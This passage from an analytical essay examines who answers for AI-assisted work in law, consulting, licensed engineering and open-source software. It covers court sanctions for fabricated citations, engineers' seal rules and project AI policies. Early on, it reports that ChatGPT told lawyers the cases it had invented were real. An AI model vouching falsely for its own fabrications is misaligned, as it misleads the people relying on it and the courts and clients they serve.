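In *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023, one lawyer did the research with ChatGPT and another signed the filing. According to Sarma, when the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had invented were real, it answered that they were. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, with each liable for the whole amount. According to Gan's *The AI Accountability Reckoning*, they also had to write to every judge to whom ChatGPT had falsely attributed an opinion.

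The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, sets out lawyers' duties when they use AI. Lawyers must understand what their AI tools can and can't do, and relying on AI output without appropriate verification may breach their duty of competence. Supervising lawyers must make sure that others in the firm comply. The amount of checking required varies. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not have to read every other contract in the set. A more reliable tool can therefore reduce how much checking the duty requires, but the lawyer remains just as responsible for the result.

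England's High Court took a similar view in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). In a homeless man's claim against the council, a trainee barrister had cited five cases that didn't exist. When the council's solicitor pointed this out, the trainee drafted the reply, which called the errors "cosmetic". She denied using AI for her research but later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. In a second case heard at the same time, a solicitor had relied on legal research that his client had done with AI.

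The judges said that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, and that lawyers who rely on someone else's research have the same duty. They compared this duty to that of a lawyer relying on a trainee's work. It made little difference whether the barrister had used AI, because she had to check the cases either way. She and the law centre that instructed her each had to pay the council £2,000. The court's powers range from public criticism to contempt proceedings and referral to the police, but it decided against contempt proceedings on the facts, as Carter and Kher note in *AI & access to justice*.

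The court considered who had real control. A paralegal had sent the "cosmetic" email under her own name, and an earlier judge had blamed the solicitors' side as well as the barrister. After seeing the internal messages, the court found that the paralegal had only followed instructions from her supervisor and the barrister, and it cleared her completely. It also warned heads of chambers and managing partners that in future it would ask what they had done to prevent such mistakes.

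American judges have made similar distinctions. In a Delaware case that Law360 reports in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute, though he took responsibility for its errors.

### The Butler Snow case

*Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, gives the most detailed account of how a firm lets an invented citation through. A lawyer at Butler Snow, which was defending a former head of Alabama's prisons, drafted two routine motions and sent them to his supervisors. One supervisor, a partner, added citations from ChatGPT without checking them. The drafter looked over the partner's changes for typing errors, then signed and filed the motions, which contained five false citations. The leader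 of their practice group, whose name was also on both motions, never read one of them and replied to the other within about 15 minutes.

Each man had a reason to think someone else had checked. The drafter didn't normally check citations that his supervisors added, and the group leader said he wouldn't have expected the drafter to. Similarly, the technologists at Suburban wouldn't openly correct a doctor. The judge didn't accept the custom of leaving supervisors' citations unchecked as an excuse. Signing carries a "personal, nondelegable responsibility", in the Supreme Court's words. Even a spot check would have exposed the problem.

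The drafter wasn't in a moral crumple zone, because he had the time and the right to look up five cases, though checking his boss's work may have been awkward. The judge released two other lawyers whose names were on the motions but who had taken no part in them.

She reprimanded the other three publicly, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also required them to show the order to their clients, their opponents and the judges in their other cases. Real cases turned out to support the same legal points, but she called that "pure luck" and did not reduce the sanctions. Lighter sanctions for being right would have encouraged lawyers who already felt sure of the law to skip checking their citations.

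The judge did not punish the firm, Butler Snow, and concluded that it had acted reasonably. The firm had warned its lawyers about AI in June 2023, required written permission to use it for research and told them to check the results. After the false citations came to light, it paid another firm to check more than 2,400 citations in its filings, which found no more fabrications.

Gan takes this as evidence that good internal rules protect a firm. They probably help, but Butler Snow also benefited from the type of motion involved. The usual federal rule on false filings makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances. But the citations appeared in motions about the exchange of evidence, which that rule doesn't cover, so the judge had to rely on her inherent powers and look for something close to bad faith. If the same citations had appeared in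 an ordinary motion, the firm might have had to share the punishment.

A Delaware court also spared a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The court instead ordered the lawyer, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500 himself (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*). If courts regularly spare firms that have a policy, firms will have a strong reason to write one but less reason to check whether anyone follows it.

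A mistake can also harm people who had no part in it. In April 2026, according to Fortune (2026), a family in Alabama lost their appeal over a trust because their lawyer had cited cases that didn't exist. The state's supreme court also barred the lawyer from filing there without another lawyer's sign-off.

### Whether sanctions have reduced the problem

The researcher Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. It grew from about 380 decisions in early October 2025 to 2,334 by late November 2026. In *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, Robert (2026) gives quarterly counts for 2026 of 462, 435 and 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. If these counts are right, the problem peaked early in the year.

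The recorded fall may overstate the real one. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years. But Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports only about 712 in the database at the end of 2025. Charlotin must have added more than 200 older decisions since then, and he will presumably find more from recent months too. Judges may also have become less inclined to write about a mistake that is now common. On the other hand, lawyers are probably using AI more than they did a year ago, so even a flat count would mean fewer mistakes per AI-assisted filing.

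Penalties have grown. In early 2026 a federal judge in Oregon ordered two lawyers to pay about $110,000 over 23 invented citations and eight invented quotations, which Fortune calls the largest such penalty in American legal history. But a typical penalty is much smaller. Of the 50 newest decisions in Charlotin's database in early May 2026, 18 involved lawyers, and the database lists a monetary penalty for nine of those, with a median of $2,500.

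The liability example shows why penalties of this size may not matter much. The signer who bears a tenth of the loss saves $90 by checking. If he also faces a $5,000 fine, as in *Mata*, and courts catch every error, checking lowers his chance of being fined by 1.8 percentage points, which is worth another $90. The total of $180 is still less than the $200 cost of checking. If courts catch only half the errors, the fine has to be more than $12,000 to make checking worthwhile for him.

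Courts also sanction lawyers inconsistently. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a federal appeal in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* argues that uneven punishment has failed to deter lawyers and that Congress should require courts to report sanctions. The judge in the Butler Snow case likewise wrote that if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite".

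The example leaves out the damage to a lawyer's reputation, which may be a far greater loss than the fine. It also assumes that the lawyer calculates whether checking is worthwhile. Looking up five citations takes perhaps ten minutes, so under almost any assumptions the Butler Snow partner would have gained by checking. He knew the firm's policy and had seen the warnings, but he added citations to one of the motions at about 2:45 on a Sunday morning. A larger fine doesn't help much if a lawyer working at that hour isn't thinking about fines, but the firm's new rule that someone must confirm every citation before filing might help.

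Charlotin mostly credits better AI for the recent fall, calling hallucinations "mostly a technical issue". Others are less sure. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting prompts. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, a higher rate than some earlier models. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which made checking slower. But GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, and the models lawyers have used since may be much better. Matthew Lee, a barrister who tracks British cases, admits in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that he was wrong to expect better technology to have solved the problem by now.

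Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves could separate the effect of sanctions from the effect of better AI. Better AI helps both groups, while the threat to a career affects only lawyers. Of Charlotin's 50 decisions, 28 involved people representing themselves. Most of them received a warning at worst, and the database lists no monetary penalty for any of them. In Lee's collection, which includes suspected cases, self-represented people make up 64% of the entries and lawyers 18%. If invented citations are falling faster among lawyers, sanctions or professional training are probably helping. If both groups are improving at the same rate, better AI is probably the cause. Charlotin's database records which party used AI, so this comparison is possible.

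Lawyers may also be making mistakes that are harder to spot. In the Delaware case that Brinsa describes, the lawyer learned that his brief contained invented quotations and filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Anyone can check within a minute that a case exists, but they have to read it to find out whether it supports the argument. If AI stops inventing cases but keeps misdescribing real ones, there will be fewer obvious fakes and checking will take longer.

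False references also get into research papers, where fewer people check them. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that at least 146,932 references in 2025 were to nonexistent works. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them. Researchers are responsible for their references, just as lawyers are, but a researcher has no opponent who gains by exposing a false one. Yin's number comes from an audit and Charlotin's from what judges noticed, so comparing them doesn't show which profession is more careful.

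### When the firm pays

Courts can't discipline consultants as they can lawyers, so clients have to rely on their contracts. In 2025 Deloitte Australia delivered a report to the Australian government on the computer system that penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic work that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a language model, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The government said the report's recommendations hadn't changed.

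This is the reverse of the Butler Snow case, because the firm paid and the public never learned which consultants had failed to check the report. That may be fairer if the firm had set the deadlines and supplied the AI. But a partial refund gives a firm only a weak reason to check, because its size depends on the fee and not on the harm a bad report could do. The refund also came only because an outsider read the footnotes. Hale (2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* that another large consulting firm has since had the same problem.

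A firm that faces a larger claim would normally turn to its insurer, but insurers have begun to limit cover for claims involving AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let general business liability policies exclude harm caused by generative AI. Those policies usually don't cover professional mistakes anyway, so law and engineering firms have more to fear from a clause drafted by the insurer W. R. Berkley, which excludes claims connected with almost any use of AI from professional liability cover.

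An insurance exclusion can make a firm more careful. If the firm in the liability example has insurance with a $5,000 deductible, it bears only a tenth of the $50,000 loss and skips the check, unless the insurer requires the check or charges more without it. If the firm has no coverage, it bears the whole loss and checks. But if it has only $5,000 in assets, it still bears only a tenth of the loss, and the victim has nobody to collect the rest from.

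Insurers worry more about many customers making the same error than about a single error. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 2% chance of a $50,000 loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 20 a year, totaling $1 million, and will almost never see more than 40. If all the firms use the same model and it fails them all at once, the average is still $1 million a year, but the losses come together, as $50 million about once every 50 years. That might bankrupt an insurer that could easily cover separate mistakes by careless individuals.

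Some insurers sell cover for AI errors instead of excluding them. In 2025 the startup Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay out when an AI system performs much worse than it did in initial tests. To price such a policy, the insurer has to measure how often the system fails. A firm with a more reliable system could pay a lower premium, and might need less human checking to qualify for cover, without any change in the law.

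## Engineering: what a licensed engineer must do before sealing AI-assisted work

Licensing law limits what an American engineer may sign when she designs a bridge or a water system. This limit applies in addition to whatever human checking an insurer decides to require before it covers her firm's AI.

Each state licenses engineers, and each licensed engineer has a seal, which is a stamp or electronic mark with their name and licence number. Structural plans for most large buildings need a seal before the city will issue a permit. According to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an engineer who seals a document confirms that she prepared the work or directly controlled or supervised it, that in her opinion it meets the profession's usual standards, and that it is ready for a building official to review.

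Even if a design meets those standards, the engineer may have no right to seal it. ASCE (2005) describes an engineer who checked every calculation in a set of plans before sealing them. The checking made no difference to the licensing board, because the engineer had neither prepared the plans nor supervised the people who did.

That engineer lacked responsible charge, which includes direct control and personal supervision of the work, according to NCEES, the council of state licensing boards. Under the stricter definition in NSPE's *Responsible Charge*, the engineer must be "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion", and must make the engineering decisions herself or direct the people who make them. Reviewing drawings after someone else has prepared them is not enough.

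States use their own wording. Minnesota's rules require the signer to be the person whose "professional skill and judgment are embodied in the document". Utah's sealing law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, includes a thorough review and any necessary corrections among its conditions for some plans. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these laws grant an engineer formal authority only if she also had real authority. When an AI system prepares the first draft, it is harder to tell whether she had real authority.

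### A careful report and a careless design

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review addressed this problem in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, which the society's newsletter *PE Matters* (2025) listed as new in September 2025. Unlike a state board, NSPE can't take away a licence, but few other rulings apply the rules to AI in as much detail.

The case concerns "Engineer A", an experienced environmental engineer. A client wanted a report on a newly recognised contaminant, including an analysis of groundwater data from one site. The client also wanted plans for changing the groundwater infrastructure there. Engineer A was less confident in writing than in engineering, and the mentor who used to review the drafts had retired. So Engineer A had one AI system draft the report and used another for the plans, which was new to the market and unfamiliar to Engineer A.

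| | Report | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| What Engineer A gave the AI | The client's information, then a few prompts to refine the draft | The client's information |
| How Engineer A checked the output | Compared key facts with journal articles, searched for copied wording and made small edits | Gave it a cursory review and adjusted some elements to suit the site |
| What the client noticed | An unusually polished introduction, as if the report had two authors | Misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local regulations required |
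| What the board concluded | Partly ethical and partly unethical | Unethical, because Engineer A had not kept responsible charge |

The board's objections to the report had nothing to do with its accuracy. Engineer A had put the client's private information into an open-source AI system without permission, which the board considered tantamount to publishing it, and had not cited the necessary technical sources. (Whether the software is open-source matters less than where it runs. A program on the engineer's own computer need not send the data anywhere.)

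The board objected to the cursory review, not to the use of AI drafting tools, and wrote that AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as work by people. But it also quoted NSPE's definition of responsible charge, under which even a thorough review of finished plans would fall short. The case therefore leaves open how the board would have ruled if Engineer A had checked the plans as carefully as the report.

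The board's reasoning about the report suggests it would have approved. It held that the report stayed under Engineer A's "direction and control" because Engineer A reviewed, fact-checked and edited it, nearly all after the AI had written the draft. This is hard to reconcile with the definition the board applied to the plans.

The board also seems to contradict itself on whether Engineer A should have told the client about the AI. In the discussion, it reasoned that AI had "fundamentally shaped" both documents, which warranted disclosure under the rule that engineers "shall give credit" to those who deserve it. But in the conclusion, it found no professional or ethical obligation to disclose unless the contract required it, and only encouraged engineers to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role.

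The inconsistency probably arises because the discussion treats AI more like a colleague, while the conclusion explicitly compares it with other design software. An engineer credits a colleague who drafted half a report but doesn't credit a spreadsheet. Engineers may have to disclose using AI anyway because of the finding on confidentiality, since they can't ask permission to put a client's data into an AI system without mentioning the system.

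An NSPE training course on the case points out that nobody had replaced Engineer A's retired mentor. The board's ruling concerns only Engineer A, who still should have checked the plans. But whoever ran the firm had left the plans without a second reader at about the time Engineer A began using an unfamiliar tool.

### How the board dealt with earlier tools

The board had faced a similar problem in Case 90-6, NSPE's *Use Of Cadd System*, about computer-assisted drafting and design. It ruled that engineers could seal drawings that they or people under their direction and control had made with such a system. It also gave an early description of automation bias, warning that because the system had worked well before, an engineer might accept a solution she didn't fully understand.

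In Case 86-2, the chief engineer of a large firm had sealed plans by his staff without reviewing them in detail. He helped set the concept and the design requirements and answered technical questions, but the firm had too many projects for him to check them all, and he trusted the people he had hired. The board ruled this unethical, reading "direction and control" so literally that an engineer would have had to do every task himself before sealing the work.

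Many engineers protested that large firms didn't work that way. In Case 90-6 the board gave in, though it insisted it was only clarifying the earlier ruling. An engineer could now seal other people's plans after he had "checked and reviewed" them "in some detail". The board explained that the code of ethics must reflect the profession's prevailing practices and not impose "an impossible or idealistic standard".

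This is an example of a norm following practice. If letting AI produce whole designs becomes normal, the board has a precedent for relaxing the standard again. But the norm has also become stricter. NSPE's *BER Case 20-02* acknowledges that NSPE's current definition of responsible charge, revised in 2019, "goes further" than the standard in Case 90-6. Most large firms presumably still rely on review by senior engineers, so practice alone can't explain the stricter wording.

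In Case 98-3, NSPE's *Use Of CD-ROM For Highway Design*, a chemical engineer received an advertisement for a CD-ROM that promised to make designing any construction project "as easy as pointing and clicking your mouse". He had no experience designing buildings or roads, but he ordered the CD-ROM and began offering those services. The board ruled this unethical and compared it to buying a certificate from a diploma mill.

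The board objected that the engineer couldn't have known whether the CD-ROM's designs were sound. It didn't ask whether they were, and none had failed. A much better product would presumably have led to the same ruling, unless it gave someone outside the field a way to tell a good highway design from a bad one.

Regulators have applied this principle to AI almost unchanged. In 2025, NCEES adopted a position statement that engineers must not use AI to practise outside their competence, and the licensing boards of Texas and North Carolina have given similar guidance. A chemical engineer therefore may not use AI to size structural beams, though an experienced structural engineer may.

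### When the AI designs first

Under NSPE's definition, an engineer who only checks a finished AI design may not seal it. Suppose two engineers each need a steel frame for a four-storey office. The first gives the AI the architect's drawings, gets back a complete design in ten minutes and spends two days checking it. The second decides where the columns will stand, which floor will hold the archive and how the building will resist the wind. She then asks the AI for several frames within those limits, rejects two, changes a third and spends a day checking it. Even if the two engineers end up with identical drawings, only the second may seal hers.

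There are good reasons for this. A reviewer can usually spot a mistake in what the drawings show more easily than something they leave out, such as the safety features missing from Engineer A's plans. The second engineer will know about the archive because she had to decide where to put it. She can also explain her choices to a building official, or to someone who wants to remove a wall twenty years later.

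The requirement also stops engineers from selling their seals. NSPE's *Responsible Charge Sealing Drawings* describes sealing other people's work in this way as unethical "plan-stamping." With AI, an engineer could do this without a drafting office to supply the plans.

However, the first engineer spent twice as long checking. If her review is just as likely to catch a missing archive, the definition adds work without adding safety, and mostly protects the profession's claim to the design stage. The case for early involvement is plausible but unproven. Researchers could test it by planting errors in AI designs, as they have in medical advice, and comparing engineers who set the limits beforehand with engineers who only review.

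An engineer can still meet the definition when AI produces the whole first design, if that design counts as an intermediate step rather than the result. She would be involved at conception, when she sets the requirements, and again when she challenges and revises the AI's design. But NSPE doesn't specify how much involvement is enough. An engineer who writes a prompt stating the number of floors and the budget is somewhat involved in conception, though she leaves nearly every engineering decision to the AI.

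The ethics board tried to fill this gap in Case 24-2 by comparing AI with an engineering intern. An engineer supervising an intern sets guidelines and constraints, questions the intern's recommendations, and accepts the result only once she understands it and is satisfied that it meets professional standards. The board wants her to treat AI the same way. The comparison answers part of the problem, because an intern can also produce a complete first draft while the supervisor keeps responsible charge.

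But an intern might spend two weeks on the frame, which gives the engineer time to look at half-finished work and correct a bad assumption before the rest of the design depends on it. With an AI that finishes in ten minutes, she has little chance to do this unless she breaks the job into stages. She also learns over several months which mistakes a particular intern tends to make, whereas an update can change an AI system's mistakes overnight.

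The difference in speed affects how much one person can supervise. If an intern produces a design every two weeks and each design takes two days to review, an engineer can supervise at most five interns in ten working days, if she does nothing else. An AI can give her five designs in an hour. She then has the same problem as the chief engineer in Case 86-2, and she can't tell from the comparison with an intern when to stop accepting more designs.

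Other regulators regard the question as open. The Florida Board of Professional Engineers asks whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something an algorithm produced, and answers only that a licensed engineer in responsible charge must take responsibility. *NCARB's Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture* (Building Enclosure) reports that the council of US architects' licensing boards plans to reassess whether "responsible control", its equivalent of responsible charge, suits AI. As of October 2026, an NSPE working group was still studying AI agents and engineers' obligations, according to the event notice for *AI and the Licensed Engineer* (2026).

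### Reproducing the result without AI

State boards can suspend an engineer's licence, so their guidance matters more than NSPE's to an engineer deciding what to seal. Two boards have handled AI quite differently.

In its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees*, the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors (2024) treats AI like any other software tool. Engineers should review its output to ensure it is "complete, accurate, and consistent" with accepted engineering principles. They should also stay within their existing competence and protect their clients' data. The board decided its existing rules were adequate.

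An AI-generated design can include decisions, such as where to put the columns, that an engineer using a calculator still has to make. This difference weakens the case for treating AI as a tool like a calculator. Treating it that way would avoid some of the difficulty with responsible charge, because if the AI's design counted as the engineer's own work, there would be no one else's work to supervise.

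The *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* from the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) state that an engineer who uses AI must exercise direct control, oversee all input data and "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". She should be directly involved both during the work and at the end, and keep records that support her claim to responsible charge.

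The North Carolina guidelines require engineers to be able to reproduce the AI's output, but not to reproduce it every time. By the handover rule, AI can never be the cheaper option if an engineer has to redo every $400 calculation. A firm in North Carolina can still save money by having engineers who could redo the work check only what they consider necessary.

A result that no person could calculate by hand is a useful test of both approaches. Suppose the office frame has 500 joints, each of which can shift in three directions and rotate in three. Finding the forces in the frame then means solving 3,000 simultaneous equations. The method taught in schools needs roughly n³/3 multiplications for n equations, which is 9 billion here. At ten seconds each, they would take about 2,850 years. Structural engineers know shortcuts that make this far faster, but still nobody would do the calculation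 by hand.

The frame still passes North Carolina's test, which requires the engineer to be able to reproduce the result without AI. She can do that by entering the frame into an ordinary structural analysis program. She can do the same in Texas, so for most building frames the difference between the two states' rules may matter little in practice.

They differ more where no ordinary method exists. Suppose a city wants an engineer's sealed advice on which 100 of its 10,000 water pipes to replace first. An AI system trained on past bursts ranks the pipes by combining their age, soil, pressure and traffic in ways no one can write as a formula. The engineer tests it on last year's records. Of the 100 pipes it would have ranked highest, 30 burst, compared with 10 of the 100 the city's current method picked.

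On a plain reading, the North Carolina engineer can't rely on this ranking because she couldn't reproduce it without the AI, so the city would have to use the method that finds a third as many bursts. The Texas engineer could rely on it if the test satisfies her duty to ensure the output is accurate. But the test shows only that the system works well on average, and the Texas opinion doesn't settle whether that is enough.

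The NCEES position statement falls between the two. It calls for "independent checks" of AI outputs and for results that others can verify, with documented methods, data and assumptions. An independent check can be much simpler than a full recalculation. For example, the upward forces at the frame's supports must add up to the total load. If the building weighs 20,000 kilonewtons and the supports carry 18,000, the calculation contains an error. This check would catch a load that the AI dropped during the calculation but not one that it put on the wrong floor. Idaho's licensing board sent the statement to its engineers in January 2026 with a letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), which explains that the statement is not law in Idaho.

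Comparing Texas and North Carolina could test the institutional explanation, because engineers in both states can buy the same AI. If firms that work in both states use it for pipe rankings in Texas but refuse to in North Carolina, the rule is changing what engineers let AI do. If they use it equally in both, either the boards don't enforce the difference or engineers demand the same checks regardless of the rules.

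### Engineers who don't need a seal

Many American engineers don't have to meet these conditions. State licensing laws commonly exempt engineers who work for a manufacturer and design its products, such as cars or factory equipment. Most people who write safety-critical software don't need a licence either. NSPE's *Industrial Exemptions* calls on states to abolish the exemptions and require a licence for anyone in responsible charge of engineering that could affect public safety.

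A consulting engineer designs a steel frame for a warehouse, and an engineer at a forklift manufacturer designs a steel lifting mast. Both use the same AI, but only the consultant's design needs a seal. If licensing is what keeps people involved in design, the manufacturer would be expected to hand over more of the work to the AI.

The manufacturer might rely more on AI for another reason, though. It can build a mast, load it until it breaks and correct the design before selling any. If that costs $50,000 and the company sells 10,000 forklifts, the test adds $5 to the cost of each. A warehouse is usually a one-off, and nobody can load it to destruction first. Because the manufacturer's verification cost per product is far lower, the capability explanation also predicts that the manufacturer will rely more on AI. The manufacturer is also subject to institutions, since customers injured by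 a defective forklift can sue it.

A better comparison would use something that both licensed and exempt engineers design, such as a steel storage platform. A manufacturer might sell one from a catalogue in a state that exempts its engineers from licensing, while a licensed consultant designs a similar one for a single customer. If both could check the design equally well but the consultant gave less of the work to AI, licensing would be the likely reason.

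NSPE's campaign against the exemptions is consistent with its proposal to hold the people who build safety-relevant AI to the standards of licensed engineers. Both policies might make products safer, and both would extend the profession's jurisdiction. NSPE can sincerely want safer products even if its members also benefit from the wider jurisdiction.

In the UK, the law doesn't reserve the title "engineer" or most engineering work for licensed people, so professional bodies have to rely more on persuasion. The Chartered Institution of Building Services Engineers (CIBSE) covers heating, ventilation, lighting and other building systems. In November 2026 it published a position statement on the opportunities, risks and safeguards of AI in building engineering (Traviss, 2026, *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering*). Drafting a position statement was the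 first task of a working group that includes engineers, architects, an AI lawyer and people from AI start-ups (CIBSE Journal, *CIBSE assembles AI working group to shape future of building services*).

Such statements may have limited effect on their own. In evidence to the British government, CIBSE (2026) argued that voluntary adoption of good frameworks "does not work at scale" and that the government should make some competence requirements mandatory. Clients could have a similar effect by using their contracts to require engineers to follow the AI statement. British surveyors already have a professional standard on AI, in effect since 9 March 2026. RICS's *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors professional judgement* explains that it applies when an AI output has a material impact on a service.

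Other European countries are closer to the American system. According to Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026), engineers in many of them have the authority to certify or sign off work, a personal responsibility they can't delegate to a tool. The federation advises engineers to treat AI outputs as "preliminary inputs requiring verification".

### Why there are no AI cases yet

No American licensing board appears to have publicly disciplined an engineer for misusing AI, but lawyers have been disciplined for it. In *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney*, the Board of Immigration Appeals (2026) suspended a lawyer for six months for filing a brief with AI-invented material and making false statements about his use of AI. A federal appeals court had already done the same.

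Engineers may be more careful, but their mistakes are also harder to find. No opposing party checks a design for weak beams, just as none checks a research paper for false references. Structures also have safety margins, so a beam that is 10% too weak may stand for a century without anyone noticing.

Boards may also be punishing the misuse of AI without knowing it, because they regularly discipline engineers for sealing work they didn't control. In November 2025 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors (2025) recorded a violation by an engineer who had sealed work that he had not done, directly supervised or, in the case of standard specifications, reviewed and selected. AI isn't mentioned in the record, but the violation could have been the same if an AI had drawn the plans, and a board that regards AI as just another tool would have little reason to mention it.

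A sealed drawing doesn't show whether the engineer spent a month or ten minutes on it. To find out, a board would need the prompts, the rejected versions and the engineer's own calculations. Under North Carolina's guidelines, engineers should keep such records, but the Texas opinion on AI doesn't mention them.

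## Software: who owns code that an AI wrote

Programmers already keep the kind of records that an engineering board would need. Most teams store their code in a system that logs every change, who proposed it, who approved it and what they wrote to each other about it. But most programmers are unlicensed and don't answer to a board. Whoever runs a software project or firm decides what its members may hand over to AI, and can change the rule quickly.

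A programmer who "owns" a piece of code is responsible for explaining it and fixing it when it breaks. This kind of ownership is separate from copyright, which depends on who counts as the code's author.

A programmer who wants to change a shared program usually opens a pull request, a proposal that shows which lines she would add or remove. In code review, a colleague reads the proposal, asks questions and either approves it or asks for changes. Someone with permission then merges the approved proposal into the program. In an open-source project, which lets anyone read and reuse its code, the proposal often comes from a stranger. The project's maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide whether to accept it.

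Contributors and maintainers can both be responsible for the same code. The maintainers of uv, a tool for installing Python software, say that contributors remain responsible for the code they publish, while maintainers are responsible for what they merge and release (Hora and Robbes, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, 2026).

### Signing off on the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers and all Android phones. Everyone who contributes code to it adds a line reading "Signed-off-by", with their name and email address. By adding this line, they certify under the Developer Certificate of Origin that they wrote the code or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's licence, and they accept that the project will keep a public record of their contribution. Maintainers who pass the code along add their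 own lines, so the record shows who handled it. Kernel developers introduced the certificate in 2004, the year after the software company SCO sued IBM for allegedly copying its code into Linux.

Unlike an engineer's seal, which covers the quality of a design, the certificate covers only where the code came from, so a contributor could truthfully sign off on a change that crashes every computer it runs on.

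The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line to code, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person submitting the code must review everything the AI generated, make sure the licence allows it, sign off in their own name and take full responsibility for the contribution.

These rules still leave most of the work to the AI. When someone uses an assistant to look for bugs, the assistant should try to write a small program that triggers the bug, and stop if the bug isn't real. If the bug is real, the assistant has to write a fix, test it, describe it and work out which maintainers should receive it. The fix is required because an AI that can find a bug can nearly always repair it. The assistant then leaves the result for the person to review, since it "must never send anything itself".

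Much of this procedure is meant to reduce the time maintainers spend checking reports. A maintainer who can run a program that reproduces the bug knows within minutes that it is real, while an unverified report might take an afternoon to investigate. According to the documentation, many unverified reports turn out to be wrong, and maintainers waste too much time on them.

A kernel contributor may get involved only after the AI has finished, as long as she reviews all the code, but a licensed engineer couldn't work this way under NSPE's definition of responsible charge. One reason for the difference may be that there are more chances to catch a mistake in kernel code, since a maintainer reads the change after the contributor and other people test it before release. It is also much easier to undo a bad change than to replace a faulty beam.

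Nobody can tell from a contributor's signature whether she reviewed the code. Maintainers can ask her questions about it and ignore her future contributions if she can't answer, but they can't fine her or take away a licence.

### What open-source projects allow

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, looked for rules like the kernel's in the 2,000 most popular active projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They found AI policies in 245 of them, about 12%, but may have missed some because they searched particular files for particular words. They added policies from 36 other well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel, for a total of 281.

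| What the policy does | Share of the 281 policies |
|---|---|
| Permits AI in code contributions | 76.2% |
| Encourages AI in code contributions | 7.1% |
| Forbids AI in code contributions | 14.9% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement | 67.3% |
| Requires contributors to disclose their use of AI | 48.8% |
| Makes the human contributor accountable | 43.4% |
| Forbids AI in communication with other people | 27.8% |

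Of the policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code, and 14.9%, or 42 policies, forbid it. Even if all 42 belonged to the 2,000 popular projects, only about 2% of those projects would have a written ban. Most of the rest have no written policy, but their maintainers may still reject AI-written code.

"High" human involvement generally means that contributors must understand, test or review the code and be able to answer questions about it. Only nine policies explicitly allow less. Under one of them, for the Gemini Voyager project, contributors needn't fully understand every line the AI wrote. No policy releases contributors from accountability, although more than half don't mention it.

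The rules on communication are harder to explain by what AI can do. Language models write fluent comments, yet twice as many policies forbid AI in communication as permit it. Fluency may be part of the problem. A contributor's explanation of why they changed a line helps show the maintainer whether they understand the change. If an AI writes the explanation, the maintainer can't tell whether the person who is supposed to be responsible understands it. Bitcoin's maintainers, for example, expect anyone reporting a problem to be able to describe it in their own words.

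These policies are very new. Hora and colleagues also tracked 92 files devoted entirely to AI rules. Projects created 84 of them in 2026, and half of the 92 have already changed at least once. In one change, maintainers barred AI from easy tasks that come with instructions. Projects usually set such tasks aside for beginners, so the maintainers may have wanted to protect the practice that helps people become experts.

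It is less clear whether projects are becoming more permissive. Hora and Robbes's earlier study of 118 policies found that 78% allowed AI, compared with 83.3% in the later one. But the earlier study counted policies that discouraged AI, while the later one counted policies that forbade it. The earlier study counted the social network Mastodon as discouraging AI because its maintainers wrote that they "generally do not encourage" AI-assisted contributions, which isn't a ban.

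Projects enforce their rules mostly by turning contributors away. Of the 188 countermeasures against low-quality AI contributions that Hora and colleagues found, 48.4% involve closing pull requests with little or no review, 20.8% involve banning users, and 13.8% disallow unsupervised agents. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, go further and put offenders on a public list that other projects can use. The list is the closest thing in open source to a licensing board's disciplinary record, although offenders don't get a hearing.

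### Why similar projects choose differently

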